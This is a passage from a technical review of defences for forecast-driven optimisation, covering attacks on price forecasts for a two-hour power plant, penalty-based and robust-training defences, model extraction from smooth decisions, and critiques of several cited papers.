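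*Robust and learning-augmented algorithms for degradation-aware battery optimization* (Umenberger and Rasmussen, 2026) applies untrusted advice to grid batteries. Using a battery earns money today but wears it out, so operators commonly subtract a penalty for wear from the day's revenue. They usually choose the penalty's weight by trying several values or by using a stand-in such as the battery's price divided by its usable capacity. Umenberger and Rasmussen instead update the weight every day, starting from the average revenue per unit of wear so far and adjusting it, with a higher weight when the battery wears faster than planned.

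Their second algorithm accepts outside advice about the right weight. The operator picks a number ε, and the algorithm earns at least 1/(1 + ε) of what following the advice would have earned. Subject to that guarantee, it is as robust as possible. The adversary in their worst-case analysis knows the algorithm, and the proofs allow on-off decisions, which break the convexity required for the stability limit on the squared reference-action penalty. However, the model assumes that the operator knows each day's revenue function before acting, so the algorithm protects against bad advice about the future value of the battery's life but not against a false price for today.

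### When the attacker knows the penalty

A bound that holds for every error within the attack budget also covers an attacker who knows the penalty, because it includes the error that attacker would choose. The plain reference-action penalty has such a bound, since it guarantees a cost no higher than the reference action's, so publishing the penalty's weight would not weaken the guarantee. Li and colleagues likewise define the competitive ratio for predictions that an adversary picks adaptively.

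Stopping one particular attack doesn't guarantee that the penalty will stop others. Suppose a planner tests the plain penalty against the reversed forecast (60, 40) and finds that a weight of 15 keeps the plant at (5, 5). An attacker who knows the weight sends (61, 39) instead, and the plant buys everything in the second hour for €600. The defence costs the planner €100 on every day when the forecast is honest and prices are (40, 60), yet the attacker defeats it by shifting each price by another €1.

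The next table shows how far an informed attacker must shift each price to push the bill to €600. The true prices are (40, 60).

| Rule | Bill without an attack | Shift needed for a €600 bill |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | €400 | Just over €10 |
| Robust satisficing, target €440 | €440 | €16 |
| Plain reference-action penalty, weight 10 | €400 | Just over €17 |
| Plain reference-action penalty, weight 15 | €500 | Just under €21 |
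| Squared reference-action penalty, λ = 4 | €450 | €30 |
| Squared range penalty, μ = 10 | €440 | €40 |
| Squared reference-action penalty, λ = 10 | €480 | €60 |
| Hard limit of 3 to 7 MWh | €460 | No shift is enough |

Only the hard limit rules out the €600 bill, but a shift of just over €10 raises the bill under that limit to €540. The squared reference-action penalties keep the bill close to €500 at that shift. The best rule therefore depends on the attack budget the planner expects.

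An attacker does much better against robust satisficing with a forecast that makes the €440 target barely achievable than with one that exaggerates the price gap. Exaggeration backfires because a very cheap hour makes the target easy to meet and leaves more room for caution. With a forecast of (80, 20), the plant buys (4, 6) and pays only €520. With (45, 44), the only plan that meets the target buys everything in the second hour, so the rule can't hedge. A planner could guard against this by switching to steady running whenever the target is barely achievable.

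Some defences let an attacker make good forecasts useless with little effort. Li and colleagues describe a simple controller that follows predictions until their total error passes a threshold, then ignores them permanently. With a very low threshold, this controller has excellent consistency and robustness in theory, but one slightly false prediction would make it ignore all later ones. Li and colleagues prefer adjustable trust because the simple controller wastes moderately accurate predictions.

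### Small losses every day

An attacker may prefer many small manipulations to a single conspicuous one, and a penalty can increase the plant's losses from the small ones. In the earlier example where the price gap is equally likely to be anywhere from −€40 to €40, an attacker who shifts each price by €1 every day costs the undefended plant 50 cents a day on average. With the squared reference-action penalty at λ = 4, the same attack costs it €5 a day.

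An undefended plan changes only when the two hours cost almost the same, so a wrong choice hardly matters. But the squared penalty makes the plan respond a little to every change in the forecast, even on days with a large price gap. A plain penalty of weight 10 has a similar problem. It moves the point at which the plan changes to days with a gap of about €14, and the loss is about €3.80 a day. The hard limit of 3 to 7 MWh does not move that point and cuts the loss to 20 cents.

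These losses come on top of what the defences cost without an attack, which averages €33 a day for the squared penalty and €60 for the hard limit. With both costs included, the squared penalty lowers the plant's average bill only if a permanent attack shifts each price by more than about €15.

Small attacks are also hard to notice. If ordinary errors in the gap have a standard deviation of €20, the planner would have to compare forecasts with actual prices for about 400 days before this attack's €2 bias reached two standard errors.

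Retraining can let the effect of a small attack accumulate. Suppose λ = 10 and the plant updates its reference action every day to 90 per cent of the old one plus 10 per cent of that day's plan. The true prices are (40, 60) and (60, 40) equally often. An attacker raises the first hour's forecast price by €2 and lowers the second's by €2 every day, which moves 0.2 MWh of each day's plan from the first hour to the second. The reference action then drifts by 0.02 MWh a day on average, from (5, 5) to about (1.2, 8.8) after 190 days.

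The plant's average bill stays at €480 throughout, so its accounts would show nothing unusual. But its average purchase in the second hour rises from 5 to 9 MWh, which would benefit an attacker who sells power in that hour. The drift also makes a later attack more damaging. If the attacker now reverses a forecast of (40, 60), the plant pays €596 instead of €520.

On each day, an attack can still move the plan only a limited distance from that day's reference action, but the total movement over many days is not limited. Chen and colleagues assume that their data come from a stable process that does not depend on the decisions taken. A system that learns from its own tampered decisions violates that assumption. Computing the reference action from invoiced prices, the precaution against poisoned records, would also prevent this drift.

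### What smooth decisions reveal about the forecaster

A penalty may also help outsiders learn how the forecaster works. Without one, the two-hour plant's purchases show only which hour it expects to be cheaper. With a squared reference-action penalty, the distance between the purchase and the reference action also shows how large a price gap the plant expects. If λ is 4 and the reference action is (5, 5), a purchase of (7.5, 2.5) means the plant expected a gap of €20. If the forecaster is linear and has ten inputs, an observer who knows those inputs could work out its formula for the gap from about ten sufficiently different days. This is a derivation, and it fails on days when the plan is at a limit.

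*Preventing Model Extraction in Contextual Linear Optimization* (October 2026) studies what decisions reveal in unpenalised systems with linear forecasters. How much they reveal depends heavily on the shape of the feasible set. If every component has its own independent limits, the decisions reveal the sign of each forecast cost but not the costs' relative sizes. Adding one shared budget can let an outsider recover the whole forecaster, apart from its overall scale. If the feasible set is a ball, a single decision reveals the direction of the forecast cost vector. A squared penalty has much the same effect, because it replaces a choice among corners with a smooth response. It therefore speeds up extraction that may already be possible without the penalty.

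The paper's defence returns a neighbouring corner when the forecast is close to a decision boundary, which makes decisions less smooth. It also gives the same answer whenever the same set of candidate corners comes up, so attackers cannot average out the randomness by repeating a question. In one synthetic test, attackers recovered an undefended forecaster almost exactly within 3,000 queries. With the defence, their errors were larger at that point but still falling as they made more queries. The paper leaves attackers who take the defence into account to future work.

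A simpler option is for the plant to round its purchases to the nearest 0.5 MWh. At λ = 4, an observer can then infer the forecast gap from each plan only to within a €4 band, and rounding adds at most €5 to the bill when the gap is €20. The observer could still narrow the estimate over many days.

The leak matters most for a plant that relies on attackers not knowing which inputs to alter, because a bound that covers every false forecast within the attack budget holds even if the attacker has a perfect copy of the forecaster.

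## Making the forecaster itself robust, and how that compares

A planner can also leave the optimiser unchanged and train the forecaster against simulated attacks. For each training record, a search finds the most harmful change within a set limit, and the training algorithm adjusts the forecaster to do better under that change. The protection depends on whether the search changes the outcomes or the inputs.

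### Training against the worst outcome

Johnson-Yu, Finocchiaro and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing and Improving the Robustness of Predict-Then-Optimize Frameworks*, change the outcomes. Their robust version of decision-focused learning takes each training record through four steps:

1. The forecaster computes a forecast from the record's inputs.
2. The optimiser finds the best action for that forecast.
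3. With the action fixed, a search looks for the change in the true parameter, of length at most r, that makes the action perform worst.
4. The algorithm adjusts the forecaster's weights to improve the action's performance at the changed outcome.

They also test a robust form of two-stage learning, which finds the same worst outcome but trains the forecaster to predict it accurately.

The search in step 3 changes c after the decision-maker has acted, while tampering changes c̃ beforehand and so alters the action. Johnson-Yu and colleagues consider natural changes, such as a new virus variant that sends more patients to hospital. Their method still helps against a false forecast when only the gap between action and outcome matters. For example, a hospital three beds short is equally badly off whether demand rose by three or the forecast was three too low.

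Their hospital example shows how much a forecaster can gain by anticipating a change. Suppose that one unit in their scoring formula is one bed. The formula then gives about 0.93 when supply equals demand, 0.90 with three beds too many and only 0.33 with three too few. If demand could shift by three in either direction, the hospital should order about 1.5 beds more than it expects to need. Its worst score is then 0.87 instead of 0.33, and it loses only about 0.01 when demand is as expected. (These scores are calculated here from the published formula.)

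The paper's main theorem is about the action that is best for the expected outcome. If every change of length r harms this action equally, in any direction, and no smaller change harms it more, then no other forecast can give a better worst case. Anticipating a change can therefore help only if the objective is asymmetric around the optimum.

The proof also assumes that performance is quasiconvex in the outcome, which means that between any two outcomes it never rises above the higher of its values at those two outcomes. The paper's list of assumptions states this condition backwards. The condition is very restrictive because, when all changes of length r are equally bad, it implies that performance at the expected outcome is no better than after the worst change, so the changes do no harm. Squared error, the paper's example of a symmetric objective, does not satisfy the condition, although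 the proof's conclusion still holds for it.

Without the condition, the conclusion can fail. Suppose an action z ≥ 0 has loss (z − c)²/(1 + z)⁴ when the outcome is c, and the expected outcome of 0 can shift by 1 in either direction. The best action for the expected outcome is z = 0, which loses 1 after either shift, while z = 1 loses at most 0.25. This counterexample is derived here and does not come from the paper.

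For a linear cost, the worst change in the outcome adds r‖z‖\* to the cost, so robust training favours forecasts that lead to plans with a small norm. This doesn't help the plant that buys 10 MWh over two hours, because its optimiser chooses either (10, 0) or (0, 10) unless the two forecast prices are equal, and both plans have the same norm. Unlike retraining the forecaster, a penalty on the action can produce the plans in between.

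Johnson-Yu and colleagues ran four tasks with 30 random seeds each.

| Task | Their classification | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ordering hospital beds | Asymmetric | Both decision-focused methods beat both two-stage methods. The robust one did significantly better than the ordinary one at budgets of 3, 4 and 5 |
| Picking the most useful resource | Asymmetric | Both decision-focused methods beat both two-stage methods. Robust training mainly made results less variable |
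| Choosing a share portfolio | Symmetric | The robust methods did better, which the theory had not led them to expect |
| Choosing websites for advertisements | Symmetric | The four methods differed little |

In the asymmetric tasks, ordinary decision-focused learning did better than robust two-stage learning. Training the forecaster for decision quality helped more in those tasks than simulating attacks while training it for forecast accuracy.

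The portfolio's value is linear in the share prices, so the worst price change is a single vector and the objective is not symmetric in the theorem's sense. Robust training probably helped because it should favour portfolios with a small norm, which spread the money over more shares.

These results come from forecasters trained and tested with the same budget. When the budgets differed, robust decision-focused learning still beat robust two-stage learning in most combinations, but it could do worse when trained against changes that didn't occur in testing. The main comparison leaves out a test budget of zero, so it doesn't measure how much the protection worsens decisions when nothing is manipulated.

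### Training against false inputs

An attacker who falsifies weather data changes the forecaster's inputs, and outcome-based training never simulates this. Farhat attacked the inputs of forecasters trained with ten decision-focused methods and of a two-stage forecaster, none of them trained for robustness. On the knapsack task, many forecasters made nearly optimal decisions from very inaccurate forecasts. Farhat hypothesises that such forecasters are more vulnerable than those that also forecast accurately. The evidence is suggestive at best, because each attack on decisions used the same smooth approximation that was used to train the forecaster. A method could therefore look robust because its approximation guided the attack badly.

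The two-hour plant shows why accuracy might matter. At true prices of (40, 60), forecasts of (40, 60) and (49, 51) lead to the same plan, so training on regret alone does not distinguish between them, even though a much smaller attack can change the plan under the second. Loke, Tang and Xiao proposed decision-driven regularisation, which combines forecast accuracy with decision cost in the training objective. The accuracy term would favour the first, safer forecast here, but this point about tampering is a deduction from the example, not a result from their work.

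Adversarial training includes false inputs directly. If f is the forecaster and x its inputs, it chooses the forecaster's weights to minimise

the sum over training records of: max over ‖a‖ ≤ δ of loss(f(x + a), c)

The loss can measure forecast error or the cost of the resulting decision. *E2E-AT* (Xu, Wang and Teng, 2024) uses the decision cost for a power system that forecasts load and then schedules generators. The search for the worst case also changes quantities that the optimiser needs but the forecaster does not predict, such as generators' production costs. The training objective is α times the ordinary loss plus (1 − α) times the worst-case loss, so α, like a penalty weight, sets how much performance the operator gives up on ordinary days.

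The search for the worst change follows the slope of the loss, so it may stop at a change that is not the worst. Xu, Wang and Teng also describe an exact check for networks built from piecewise linear functions and for certain quadratic programs. Both can be written as linear constraints with yes-or-no variables, which lets a solver find the worst possible cost for a given record. This certifies the decision for that record but not for inputs the operator has yet to see, and the calculation may be too slow for large networks.

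A less sensitive forecaster does not always give safer decisions. As an illustration, suppose the plant's forecaster computes the price gap from two inputs, a weather-based estimate and an estimate from yesterday's prices, and gives each a weight of ½. Without an attack, both estimates put the gap at €20. An attacker who controls only the weather-based estimate must lower it by more than €40 to reverse the plan. Halving both weights halves the forecast's sensitivity, but the attacker's threshold stays at €40 because the forecast without an attack is also halved. Weights of 0.2 on the weather-based estimate and 0.8 on the estimate from yesterday's prices raise the threshold to €100. Robust training therefore helps this plant only if it shifts weight away from the inputs an attacker can reach, which requires the simulated attack to treat those inputs differently from the others.

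Another option is to protect the inputs without retraining the forecaster. *Explicit Defense Actions Against Test-Set Attacks* (Alfeld, Zhu and Barford, 2017) studies a fixed linear forecaster and a defender who limits how an attacker can change its future inputs. The attacker then makes the worst change still available. For forecasters of ten futures markets, the best defence action cut the forecaster's loss by 78 to 97 per cent. Those percentages depend on the assumed attacker, and they measure harm to the forecast, so a plan based on it could improve by much more or much less.

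### Training a forecaster for a robust optimiser

Caunhye, Lu and Martin-Barragan (2026), in *Smart predict-then-robustly-optimize*, combine a penalty on the action with decision-focused training. They assume a linear forecaster, ĉ = Bx. If the inputs are wrong by a, the forecast is wrong by Ba, which depends on the weights that training is trying to find. To avoid this complication, they let the forecast itself be wrong by any vector of length up to ρ. The optimiser then solves the robust counterpart with radius ρ. If z_ρ(c) is its solution for a cost vector c, and this solution is unique, their loss for a forecast ĉ is

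max{0, c·z_ρ(ĉ) − c·z_ρ(c)}

The loss is measured against what the robust optimiser would have done had it known the true costs, not against the best action under those costs, so it leaves out the cost of caution. For example, with a radius of 28.3 and prices of (40, 60), a perfect forecast has zero loss even though the two-hour plant pays €442 when it could have paid €400.

This loss is hard to minimise because it is not convex in the forecast. Caunhye and colleagues replace it with a surrogate, an upper bound that is meant to be easier to minimise. If G(z) = ĉ·z + ρ‖z‖\* is the objective the robust optimiser sees, the surrogate is

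max{0, c·z_ρ(ĉ) − c·z_ρ(c) + G(z_ρ(c)) − G(z_ρ(ĉ))}

Together, the two added terms measure how much worse the right action looks than the chosen one under the forecast costs. Their sum is never negative, and it is zero when the forecast is perfect.

The proof that this surrogate is convex appears to contain an error. The surrogate ranges over only the actions that are optimal for the robust optimiser, but the convex program the proof derives ranges over every permitted action. For example, if z can be anything from 0 to 1, ρ is zero, the forecast cost is 1 and the true cost is 2, then the surrogate is 0 but the program gives 1. The program is still convex and an upper bound on the loss, so it can be used for training, but the bound is looser than the paper claims.

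It also rewards forecasts that are too large. Substituting ĉ = 2c makes the program's loss exactly zero, while a perfect forecast can have a positive loss. For the plant with ρ = 28.3, the loss is about €31 at the true prices of (40, 60) and zero at (80, 120). An ordinary linear optimiser ignores such rescaling, but a robust one does not, because doubling the forecast has the same effect as halving ρ. At (80, 120), the robust plant buys everything in the first hour and the hedge has gone. Halving the forecasts before passing them to the robust optimiser would correct this. (The counterexample and the doubling result are derivations made for this reference.)

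The paper's guarantees are limited too. If the forecast error is at most ρ and the robust action is always unique, the surrogate is at most 2ρ‖z_ρ(c)‖\*. For the two-hour plant this bound is about €462, although no plan costs more than €200 above the best one. Another theorem shows that the surrogate is unlikely to exceed the true loss by much, but it assumes that the difference between the robust actions at the forecast and true costs is random and centred on zero. An attacker has no reason to choose manipulations that satisfy this assumption.

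Caunhye and colleagues also derive conditions under which their method should have a lower expected loss than ordinary decision-focused training. Their calculation treats the true costs as standard normal variables even when the forecast is known. This makes the forecast uninformative about the costs, so the result gives little guidance to anyone with a useful forecaster.

The task in the experiment is to route 10 units of flow through a random network at the lowest cost, with each link's cost forecast from five inputs. The forecasters were trained on 100 clean records and then tested on 100 contaminated datasets, in which each input could be anywhere from zero to six times its true value. The two comparison methods were ordinary decision-focused learning and an upstream method that made the forecasts robust by raising each cost to its worst value under the possible input errors.

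| Setting | Ordinary training, regret | Upstream robust training, regret | Training for the robust optimiser, regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 nodes, 30 links | 32.5 on average | Mostly 38 to 85 | 10.3 on average |
| Same network, ρ doubled | 32.4 on average | Median 33.1 | Lower than ordinary training in all 100 datasets |
| 20 nodes, 60 links | 28.6 on average | 11 to 43 | 7.8 on average |

The results also varied less between datasets, with a standard deviation of 2.9 in the basic setting, compared with 6.7 for ordinary training. The upstream method did poorly because raising every cost by a similar amount doesn't help the optimiser choose between routes. A box around the forecast prices failed for the same reason in the two-hour plant.

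These large improvements are weak evidence for a penalty on the action. The formula for test regret uses the ordinary optimiser, without the term ρ‖z‖\*, so the experiment as written tests a different way of training the forecaster. A bigger problem is that the formula for generating costs centres every record's costs on the same average, whatever its inputs. The best forecaster would therefore ignore the inputs, and no contamination could hurt it. Any method that makes the forecaster less responsive to its inputs has an advantage here. The contamination was also random, and the paper does not report the corresponding regret on clean test data.

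### Choosing between the forecaster and the action

The table compares these methods with the squared reference-action penalty.

| Defence | What needs retraining | Guarantee | Cost without an attack | What it must assume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust decision-focused learning | Forecaster | Best worst case in theory, if the forecaster can represent any forecast | Not shown in the main tests | Size of the change in outcomes |
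| Adversarial training on inputs | Forecaster | Worst cost for individual records, if the exact check is feasible | Adjustable through α | Which inputs can change, and by how much |
| Training for a robust optimiser | Forecaster, whenever ρ changes | Loose bound for errors up to ρ | Not reported | Size of the forecast error |
| Protecting the inputs | Nothing | Limits the worst attack on a linear forecaster | Cost of the protection | Attacker's access and limits |
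| Squared reference-action penalty | Nothing | Limits movement of the action if Z is convex and fixed | Savings lost by staying near z0 | Nothing for the stability limit, but the error size to choose a weight well |

Nobody appears to have tested robust training and the two distance penalties on the same attacked forecasts, so the table compares how they work rather than their measured performance.

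Robust training gives no protection if an attacker replaces the forecast on its way to the optimiser, because the optimiser never receives the robust forecaster's output. The hospital can keep its safety margin in this case by adding it in the optimiser instead. Suppose an attacker sends a figure three beds below true demand. If the forecaster adds the margin of 1.5 beds, the replacement removes it, and the hospital is three beds short and scores 0.33. If the optimiser adds the margin after receiving the forecast, the hospital is 1.5 beds short and scores 0.87. On an ordinary day, the margin has the same effect on the score in either place.

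A company that buys its forecasts from an outside supplier may be unable to retrain the forecaster, in which case it can defend itself only through the optimiser and its own checks on the data. Retraining is more attractive when on-off decisions make the feasible set non-convex, because a small change in the forecast can then cause a large change in the chosen action, even with a distance penalty.

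Using both makes sense when the main threat is false inputs and the reference action is usually close to the best one. Suppose, for illustration, that the two-hour plant's honest forecast error has length 10 and an attack on the inputs can add 30. Adversarial training cuts the attack's contribution to 15 but raises the honest error to 12, so the total error falls from 40 to 27. With steady running as the reference action and the penalty weight chosen to minimise the bound, the regret bounds from the earlier sections give the following limits.

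| Defence | Largest forecast error | Bound on regret |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | €566 |
| Adversarial training | 27 | €382 |
| Reference-action penalty, λ = 5.7 | 40 | €283 |
| Both, λ = 3.8 | 27 | €191 |

Each defence shrinks a different factor in the bound, so their effects multiply. Retraining also lets the planner use a smaller λ, so the plan can respond more to prices on ordinary days. But if the attacker might replace the forecast in transit, the planner should set λ for the larger error, because retraining doesn't reduce it.

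The planner should also choose λ after retraining. Adversarial training often makes forecasts less extreme, and with a squared penalty, halving the forecast prices has the same effect on the plan as doubling λ. A λ chosen for the old forecaster could therefore make the plant's plan much more cautious than intended.
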